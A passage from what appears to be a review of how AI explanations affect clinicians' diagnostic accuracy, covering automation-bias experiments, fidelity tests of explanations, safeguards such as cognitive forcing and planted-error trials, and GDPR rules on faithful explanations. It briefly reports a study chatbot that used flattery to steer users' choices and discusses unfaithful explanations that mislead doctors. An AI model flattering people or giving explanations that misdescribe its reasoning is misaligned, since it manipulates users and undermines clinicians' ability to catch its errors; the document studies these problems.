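*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects diagnosis, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a rating beside each image that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made that rating wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of the experiment.

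| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms shown with one. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the accuracy gap between right and wrong suggestions comes from the wrong ones misleading people rather than the right ones helping them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

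Experience made more difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI system's marks and once without. On some scans the system had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the marks and 23% of the time with them. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so this is weak evidence that incorrect marks don't affect experts.

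### Explanations that pointed to the fault

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

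Each participant judged two cases without help and then six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the predictions alone or with a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

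| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased model, and this improvement wasn't statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

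This result is awkward for people who want faithful explanations as a way to expose bad models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In the invented example of the pneumonia alarm, a doctor who is told that the alarm was based on the scanner type disregards it. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw a comparable warning, but it helped them little.

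One possible reason is that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not what about that part mattered. A clinician who sees a highlighted patch over the bones has to work out that the model is responding to age, and most of these participants weren't radiologists. They also saw only three biased predictions each, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A sentence such as "the model predicted pneumonia mainly because this patient is old" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

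A hospital usually doesn't know which of its AI's predictions are biased. On these figures, AI advice without explanations lowers overall accuracy once more than about 20% of predictions are biased, because the losses on those cases outweigh the gains on the others. With explanations, the threshold is about 33%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but it depends on two small differences that may be due to chance.

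### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

Language models can give clinicians the written explanations that the heatmaps lacked. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared forms of explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnoses.

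One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group shown a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than the group shown a ranked list. Neither of those groups did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the ranked-list group, only a match with the first diagnosis on the list counts.

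| GPT-4's output | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. The last row supports this only when the reasoning is compared with ranked lists. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with almost no explanation (25% to 31%).

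The ranked lists did a lot of harm when their first item was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. The harm is surprising because physicians learn to compare several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and in 65% when it listed diagnoses and only the first counted. The step-by-step group therefore saw one more right answer in every 20 cases than the single-diagnosis group. If radiologists follow right answers about 90% of the time, this difference could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups.

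Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an explanation's format from the effect of its correctness. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasoning still performed best. But when they kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, its advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with ranked lists, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI.

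Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support mattered more. It also provides little evidence about catching errors. The ranked-list group usually followed wrong diagnoses, so it could hardly have reached 95.8% unless GPT-4 was right in nearly all the remaining cases.

Whether the explanation was medically correct had little consistent effect. In the step-by-step group, radiologists followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained an error. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis themselves and ignored the reasoning. But a radiologist who accepts faulty reasoning could apply it to the next patient.

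The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful. A hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors would therefore not have learned that one format made wrong diagnoses much harder to reject.

### Other trials of wrong advice from language models

Training doctors to evaluate AI advice may not protect them either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They were free to consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

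For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points on average. The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time among physicians who received the errors, against 90.5% among the others.

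Everyone in the trial received recommendations, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The trial also didn't vary the explanations, but *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* did. Physicians answered before seeing a language model's response, after seeing it, and again after seeing the model's reasoning. When the response was biased, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and revealing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

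Telling people how reliable an answer is may help them more than explaining how the model reached it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher.

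### More confidence in diagnosing melanoma

Two studies of skin cancer tested explanations that should be unusually easy for specialists to check. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that looks for features dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of these features. It then names the features and outlines where it found them.

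These explanations are more likely to be faithful than most, because the named features determine the diagnosis. It is less certain that the outlines are faithful, since they come from a post-hoc method.

The 116 clinicians first diagnosed images without help, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with both its diagnoses and its explanations. "Balanced accuracy" in the table is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that the clinicians identified correctly.

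| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnoses made clinicians more accurate, but adding explanations brought no significant further improvement. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the system's wrong diagnoses more often when they saw explanations. That increase wasn't significant, but there is no evidence that the explanations helped clinicians reject wrong diagnoses.

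Clinicians also trusted the system more when its reasons overlapped with those they had given, but only slightly (the correlation was 0.087, where 1 would be perfect). This overlap was unrelated to their trust before they saw the explanations, so the explanations probably caused the difference. Herman had warned that people trust explanations that match what they already believe.

A second study found a benefit from explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved system on 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 images. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the system's diagnoses alone to 82.7% with explanations, or roughly half an additional image correctly diagnosed per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

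The researchers suggest several reasons for the different results. The new system was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation, while the old one also showed doubtful ones. This time the dermatologists also only had to diagnose, whereas in 2024 they had to rate their confidence and trust as well.

But everyone saw the same images twice, first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for some of the gain. The researchers consider this unlikely because doctors remember medical images poorly. Agreeing more often with a system that is usually right can also raise accuracy, so the gain doesn't show that dermatologists got better at catching the system's errors. In the 753 readings that the researchers analysed for eye movements, disagreements with the system fell from 109 to 95 once it gave explanations.

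### How rarely researchers test for harm

Most research on explanations in medical imaging doesn't examine what happens when the AI system is wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it, and 23 of the 34 that measured decisions reported an improvement. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI system had got wrong.

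Two of those six found that explanations made clinicians safer, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong classifications. In the other, diagnoses became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. Both studies that found a safety benefit used explanations designed to counter overreliance, and one of them presented opposing arguments.

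The improvements in decisions are also less impressive than the count suggests. Some studies compared clinicians given both AI advice and explanations with clinicians given neither, so the improvements may have come from the advice. For example, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI system's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps wasn't significant. Most of the 51 studies were also small, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

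### Patients and harm in practice

None of these experiments gave explanations to patients, so they can't show how often a persuasive but wrong explanation would lead a patient to refuse a treatment she needs or accept one she doesn't need.

Patients may well be more vulnerable than clinicians, because most can't check a medical explanation themselves. The volunteers in Fan and colleagues' experiment trusted wrong answers about health more than right ones, though patients deciding about their own bodies might be more careful. Patients can also ask their doctor, but that won't help much if the doctor believes the same explanation.

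The experiments don't document harm to real patients. Nearly all of them used written cases or stored images, and they ended once the clinician had answered. Spitzer and colleagues say they didn't assess patient outcomes or the harm that wrong decisions could cause.

There is little evidence from working hospitals. In one study from Ud Din and colleagues' review, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI system's predictions with heatmaps while treating patients. They didn't change their diagnoses, so the explanations apparently did neither good nor harm. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI for routine use, and in 22.4% afterwards. Relying on AI may have weakened the doctors' skills, but this isn't evidence about the effects of explanations.

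These studies therefore don't document a patient harmed by a misleading explanation, but they also give no reason to think it doesn't happen. Such harm would be hard to detect, because a hospital investigating a missed diagnosis would need to know what the explanation showed at the time and whether the doctor had relied on it.

### When explanations help

The results depend heavily on how often the AI system is right. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor who rejects a wrong one gives the right one. The system is right in a share p of cases, and an explanation raises the doctor's agreement with right diagnoses by g points and with wrong ones by h points. Her accuracy then changes by

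p · g − (1 − p) · h

In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised agreement with the system by about 4.8 points when it was wrong (h). Agreement rose by 2.4 points overall, so if the system was right 80% of the time, the rise when it was right (g) was about 1.8 points. The formula then gives an accuracy gain of about half a point. If the system were right only 60% of the time, the same explanations would lower accuracy by about 0.8 points. They break even when the system is right h/(g + h) of the time, or about 73%. These figures are only illustrative, since the estimate of h is uncertain.

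An explanation can therefore become harmful without changing. If the model's accuracy drops after a hospital buys a new scanner, its explanations will look as convincing as before, and doctors will follow more wrong diagnoses.

An explanation helps more reliably if it makes h negative, meaning that it leads doctors to reject more wrong diagnoses. The best way to do this is probably to cite evidence that doctors can quickly check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which fits the maze experiment, where highlighting a path made errors easy to see. The same effect is reasonable to expect in medicine but not yet well established. The radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning could have checked it against the scans, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as radiologists who had almost nothing to check.

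Expertise seems to help, though not consistently. In the insulin study, junior clinicians were especially vulnerable to scrambled explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from explanations. The 2025 study found no such pattern, possibly because it measured years in the profession rather than how regularly people used the technique.

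Even experts can fail to notice that an explanation is unfaithful. If an explanation mentions black dots and the mole has them, a dermatologist has no reason to suspect that the system was responding instead to a ruler beside the mole.

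## Design and testing safeguards against misleading explanations

Before the dermatologist starts using the system, an engineer can cover the ruler in the photograph and run the system again to find out whether it responds to the ruler. Other safeguards apply later, when she reads the explanation or makes her decision.

### Measuring fidelity

A fidelity test changes the inputs an explanation names and records what happens to the output. Two versions are common. Comprehensiveness removes the named inputs, which should change the output a lot if they mattered. Sufficiency keeps only the named inputs, which should change the output very little. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) cites Chan and colleagues, who found these two better than other measures at picking out faithful explanations.

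The scanner explanation of the pneumonia alarm does better than the shadow explanation on both tests, because removing the scanner's contribution stops the alarm and keeping only that contribution still sets it off.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a simpler test. An explanation passes if changing its top-ranked input moves the prediction more than changing its bottom-ranked input by the same amount. The test is easy to run but lenient. An explanation that ranked the shadow first, the scanner second and fever last would pass even though the scanner mattered most, because the shadow adds more to the prediction than fever does.

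The main weakness of these tests, and of Sullivan's elimination test, is that the altered input may be unlike the model's training data. If an engineer covers the ruler with a black rectangle and the diagnosis changes, the system may be reacting to the rectangle. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) adds that a model's response to such inputs depends partly on the random numbers its training started from. It proposes changing the training process to reduce the problem.

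Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on the same image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and varied only what replaced the deleted pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this can happen even when the model is a weighted sum. For example, suppose one input has a value of 10 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 1 and a weight of 5. Setting the first to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 0.5 for the first input and 2.5 for the second. The two tests rank the inputs in opposite orders, so a seller could choose whichever test favours its own method.

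Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the images similar to the model's training data. They designed a replacement tailored to the model, which balanced the two aims better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes another approach, which is to delete the most important inputs from the training data as well and retrain the model. The training data then includes such gaps, but the test no longer evaluates the model that the hospital uses. The paper also shows that developers can easily raise their scores on removal tests by optimising for them.

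A good fidelity score doesn't show that an explanation is medically correct. Suppose a model finds shadows by subtracting the overall brightness of an X-ray from the brightness of each patch. Removing the overall brightness would make the model less accurate, so an explanation that named it would pass a fidelity test, although overall brightness isn't a sign of pneumonia. For this kind of reason, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects to using fidelity tests as tests of correctness.

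*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) warns against the opposite mistake. If a new method's heatmaps cover a tumour better, that doesn't show that the classifier relies more on the tumour. User satisfaction doesn't show faithfulness either, so developers should report it separately, because in a combined score higher satisfaction could hide a loss of faithfulness. They should also report faithfulness under several replacements, since a result that holds for only one of them is weak.

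### Fixing the method in advance

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution method. Reporting them helps others interpret a result, but a seller could still try many methods and then report the assumptions behind whichever one gave the most flattering result.

Clinical researchers limit this kind of selection by registering their analysis before they see the results. A hospital could similarly ask a seller to register the explanation method and its settings, what will replace missing inputs, and any inputs that explanations will never mention. The seller should also register how many times it will run a method that involves chance. Martens and colleagues give the example of SHAP, whose approximate version can list different inputs as important when it starts from different random numbers.

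Comparing several methods also helps here, as long as the seller registers what users will see when the methods disagree. The seller could show the disagreement or show no explanation for that case. Always choosing the more intuitive explanation would bring back the original problem.

Sellers can still experiment privately before registering a method. An independent tester could make those experiments less useful by measuring fidelity on cases the seller has never seen. A registered method may also be unfaithful for every patient, so registration works only with a fidelity test.

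### Stating what an explanation leaves out

In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) propose warning labels that state what an explanation is for, what it must not be used for, and what could go wrong. They also want designers to state "non-goals", for example that an explanation doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A label on the pneumonia alarm might read: "This lists the inputs that raised the score most. It leaves out smaller contributions and is not evidence that the patient has pneumonia."

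Anik and Bunt haven't tested these labels. Martens and colleagues go further and propose that developers disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance. They write that users currently have to judge the quality of explanations themselves.

General warnings may not change what people do. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. Such a warning gives a doctor equal reason to doubt all of the system's advice, so she still doesn't know which advice to reject.

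Warnings may work better when they appear at the moment they apply. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used tricks such as flattery to steer their choices. People with no protection made the choice the chatbot was promoting 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those warned by a second system during the conversation. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect. Each group had only 30 people and the choices had no real consequences, but the result suggests that a warning such as "this scanner often causes false alarms" would help users more beside an affected scan than in the manual.

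The wording of the advice matters too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or police to people in mental health crises. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. People may have paid less attention to the flags, in which case they would also benefit less from correct ones.

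Designers could also show a short explanation with a link to a fuller, faithful one. Anik and Bunt studied something similar with 32 people, who read either summaries or detailed accounts of a system's training data. The detailed accounts increased trust and made people feel they understood more, but took more mental effort. Letting people open the details on demand didn't reliably reduce that effort. Some participants read only parts of the detailed accounts, so users may leave most of a fuller explanation unread.

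The fuller explanation might be most useful to auditors, who could check whether the short one left out something important. But it could also reveal private information. Martens and colleagues imagine a hospital technician who requests explanations repeatedly, works out that an anonymous patient is a coworker, and learns of the coworker's genetic risk.

### Giving users something to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user check the answer. Their test of success is whether a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies:

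| Did the explanation let people check the answer? | Did the team beat both the person and the AI system? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | Yes, but advice with a confidence score did so too | 3 |
| No | No | 21 |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already known, which is less convincing than a successful prediction. The five successes were in mazes and question answering. Fok and Weld think explanations in medicine mostly don't allow this kind of checking.

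When people can check answers perfectly, even a bad AI system helps them. If it is right in a share q of cases, and someone who works alone is right in a share s, she accepts its right answers and solves the rest herself, so her accuracy is

q + (1 − q) · s

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI system that is right only 10% of the time still raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. The gain would be smaller in practice because checking the system's answers is imperfect and takes time.

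The information people need to check an AI's answer depends on the question. A marked path shows that a maze has a way out, but it doesn't show that the path leads to the nearest of three exits. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit to check that. Similarly, a doctor deciding between pneumonia and heart failure probably needs the evidence for both. If an explanation supports pneumonia by pointing to a shadow on an X-ray, she can confirm that the shadow is there, but heart failure can also cloud an X-ray. This may be one reason the radiologists in the GPT-4 study followed wrong diagnoses even though they could compare the reasoning with the scans.

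Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, the user's ability to check the answer matters more than the explanation's faithfulness. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do, which a doctor who uses the same alarm every day needs to know.

### Asking for the user's own judgement first

People may not check an explanation even when they can. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that users have to think before accepting its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of it on 199 online participants. One group made a decision before seeing the AI system's suggestion, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third had to click to see it.

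Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient, with the three forms of forcing combined.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
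| Correct when the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI system when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy on questions the AI system got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled out most of the gain. Vasconcelos likewise notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice. Forcing is therefore most useful when wrong advice is common or when following it does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

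The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI system was wrong rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant. *AI Watchdog* found no detectable benefit from requiring people to write a response to its warnings, and it cites another study in which forcing failed to correct for a biased AI system.

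There is less evidence from clinicians. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI system's findings agreed with it less often and took no longer. Agreeing less often is an improvement only if the findings they rejected were mostly wrong.

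Bach and colleagues showed six Danish eye doctors a prototype that, among other things, asked them to justify their decisions and consider the opposite conclusion. The doctors recognised the danger of fixing on the AI system's answer, but they worried about time and disagreed about whether the prototype would make them more accurate. Denmark had 383 eye specialists for nearly 700,000 patients in 2018. With one decision per patient, a 30-second wait would add up to about 15 hours for each specialist. That may be acceptable, especially if the wait applies only to difficult cases, where the doctors thought such help would be most valuable.

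### Testing decisions with planted errors

Safeguards can fail in ways that a questionnaire won't reveal. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI system more, or liked using it more, did worse when it was wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. A hospital should therefore measure clinicians' decisions, including in cases where it knows the advice is wrong.

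The pneumonia alarm can serve as an example of such a trial. The hospital would use stored X-rays from patients whose diagnosis is now certain, so that planted errors couldn't harm anyone. It would randomly assign clinicians to four groups:

| Group | What clinicians see |
|---|---|
| A | The patient's record and X-ray |
| B | The same, with the model's verdict |
| C | The same as B, with the explanation the hospital plans to use |
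| D | The same as B, with an explanation that makes medical sense but misdescribes the model |

In groups B, C and D, half the clinicians would record their own diagnosis first. Each clinician would see ten cases with correct verdicts, so that trust develops as it would in practice, and then 40 more, ten of them with wrong verdicts. Sánchez describes a similar warm-up in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The wrong verdicts should include the model's real mistakes, such as false alarms from the faulty scanner and missed pneumonia on other machines.

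The main outcome would be how often clinicians follow the model's wrong verdicts. The hospital would also record how often they follow its right ones, how accurate their final diagnoses are, and how long they take. The hospital would weight the results for right and wrong verdicts by the model's expected error rate, because the trial contains more errors than it expects in practice.

Before the trial starts, the hospital would decide which results would stop deployment. For example, it could show the explanation only if the trial rules out that clinicians in group C follow wrong verdicts more often than those in group B by 10 percentage points or more. It could reject the whole system if, at the expected error rate, groups B and C both diagnose less accurately than group A. High ratings for trust or satisfaction wouldn't override either rule.

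The number of clinicians needed depends on how small a rise the hospital wants to rule out. If clinicians follow wrong verdicts a share r of the time, and d is the rise to rule out, the number of wrong verdicts that each group has to judge is roughly

n = 2 · r(1 − r) · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The two numbers in brackets are standard statistical values that limit the chance of wrongly approving the explanation to 2.5% and give a harmless one an 80% chance of passing. With r = 0.3, about the rate among radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning, ruling out a 10-point rise takes about 330 judgements per group, or 33 clinicians who each see ten wrong verdicts. Ruling out a 5-point rise takes about 132 clinicians per group. The real numbers would be higher, because one clinician's answers tend to resemble each other. A trial with eight clinicians, like the insulin study, is far too small to rule out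 either rise.

Clinicians in group D see a sensible but unfaithful explanation, which the insulin study lacked. If clinicians in groups C and D follow wrong verdicts equally often, the hospital can't expect them to notice when a software update makes the explanations unfaithful. Engineers would then have to repeat the fidelity test after every update.

The hospital should tell group D afterwards which explanations were false, since people can keep false lessons after they stop using an AI system. It could also test all four groups without AI a few weeks later to see whether any false lessons persist.

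Stored cases can't reproduce the pressure of a busy ward, so a hospital that passes this trial should still monitor real decisions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* suggests that language models could write realistic cases cheaply enough for hospitals to run large simulations. But its cases described scans in words, so they wouldn't show whether a radiologist can check a heatmap.

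Hospitals can also use planted errors in training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI gives deliberately wrong advice, and recommends that clinicians make a first assessment without AI. Seeing their own mistakes might teach clinicians more than the course the physicians in Pakistan took before their trial.

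### Which safeguards each view can accept

Pragmatists can accept all of these safeguards, especially the trial, which tests an explanation in use. Páez's demand for openness about limits supports labels. But a pragmatist can also accept an explanation with a low fidelity score if it leads to better decisions. A critic such as Rudin would reject that explanation for a high-stakes decision and use a readable model where possible.

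Critics who rely on tested performance would welcome the trial and could accept a result that favours giving no explanation. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations, endorse waiting times, having users record their own judgement first, and showing several explanations. Those who see some false explanations as legitimate simplifications need the fidelity test most, because they have to show that the distortion doesn't affect what the user wants to know. Sullivan's rules would supply the standard, and labels would tell users about the distortion.

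Researchers have tested only some of these safeguards with clinicians, namely descriptive flags, reliability ratings, and recording a diagnosis first. The evidence on the last comes from a small experiment. Fidelity tests and registered methods don't require clinicians, but it is unknown whether they lead to better medical decisions.

The three views would disagree most about an unfaithful explanation that passed the trial. Suppose group D made the best decisions. A pragmatist could argue for using its explanation in the kinds of cases the trial covered. A critic would reply that when the hospital eventually buys a new scanner, doctors who believe shadows trigger the alarm won't know what to watch for. Someone who defends simplifications would have to side with the critic if doctors are asking why the alarm sounded, because the explanation gets the main reason wrong.

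## What law and regulators require of explanations

Even if clinicians in group D made the best decisions, the law might not let the hospital use an explanation that misdescribes the model. This depends on the country, on whether a doctor or the software makes the decision, and on who wants the explanation. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring explanations to be faithful to the model. The other rules mostly require explanations to be understandable.

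| Rule | Who must be able to understand the explanation? | Must it be faithful? | Who could detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected | Yes | A data protection authority or court with access to the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Not expressly, though the instructions must be correct | An authority that tests the system |
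| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Not expressly | An authority or court with access to the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Nobody in particular | No, but it bans some harmful deception | An authority that can show both the deception and the harm |
| US exemption for some clinical software | The health professional | Not expressly | The Food and Drug Administration, if it investigates |

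### The GDPR and the credit score

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false.

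The Court of Justice held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, so a sensible account of some other procedure wouldn't be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment did differ from the score it sent the person it assessed, it must also explain the difference.

The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. In a case on automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that a company can't comply just by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, and that a system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. People should be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

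The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and anyone with access to the system can check it by running the system again. But the Court didn't say which changes a company must mention, so a company could try to pick the counterfactual that suited it best.

### A right without a way to check

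The Vienna court had also asked whether the woman must be able to find out if the decision was really based on the explanation she received. Its expert had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet let her check this by disclosing her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

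Such a list could help someone check the company's explanation. Suppose the company says a score is the plain average of four factors, including the person's address. Another customer on the list has 60, 80, 40 and 60 for the four factors, with the 40 for address, so his score should be 60. If the list gives 48, the company isn't using equal weights. A rule that gave address 70% of the weight and each other factor 10% would produce 48.

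This check works only if the list is genuine. A company that had supplied a false formula could use it to calculate the list, and the two would match. Only someone with access to the system in use could discover the problem.

The Court of Justice didn't adopt the expert's list or say in its answer that people must be able to verify an explanation themselves. It noted that a different part of Article 15 lets them check whether their personal data are correct. So the woman has a right to a faithful explanation but no clear way to tell whether she has received one. She had reason to be suspicious only because a very good score was inconsistent with a refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false explanation consistent with the refusal, she would have had no such clue.

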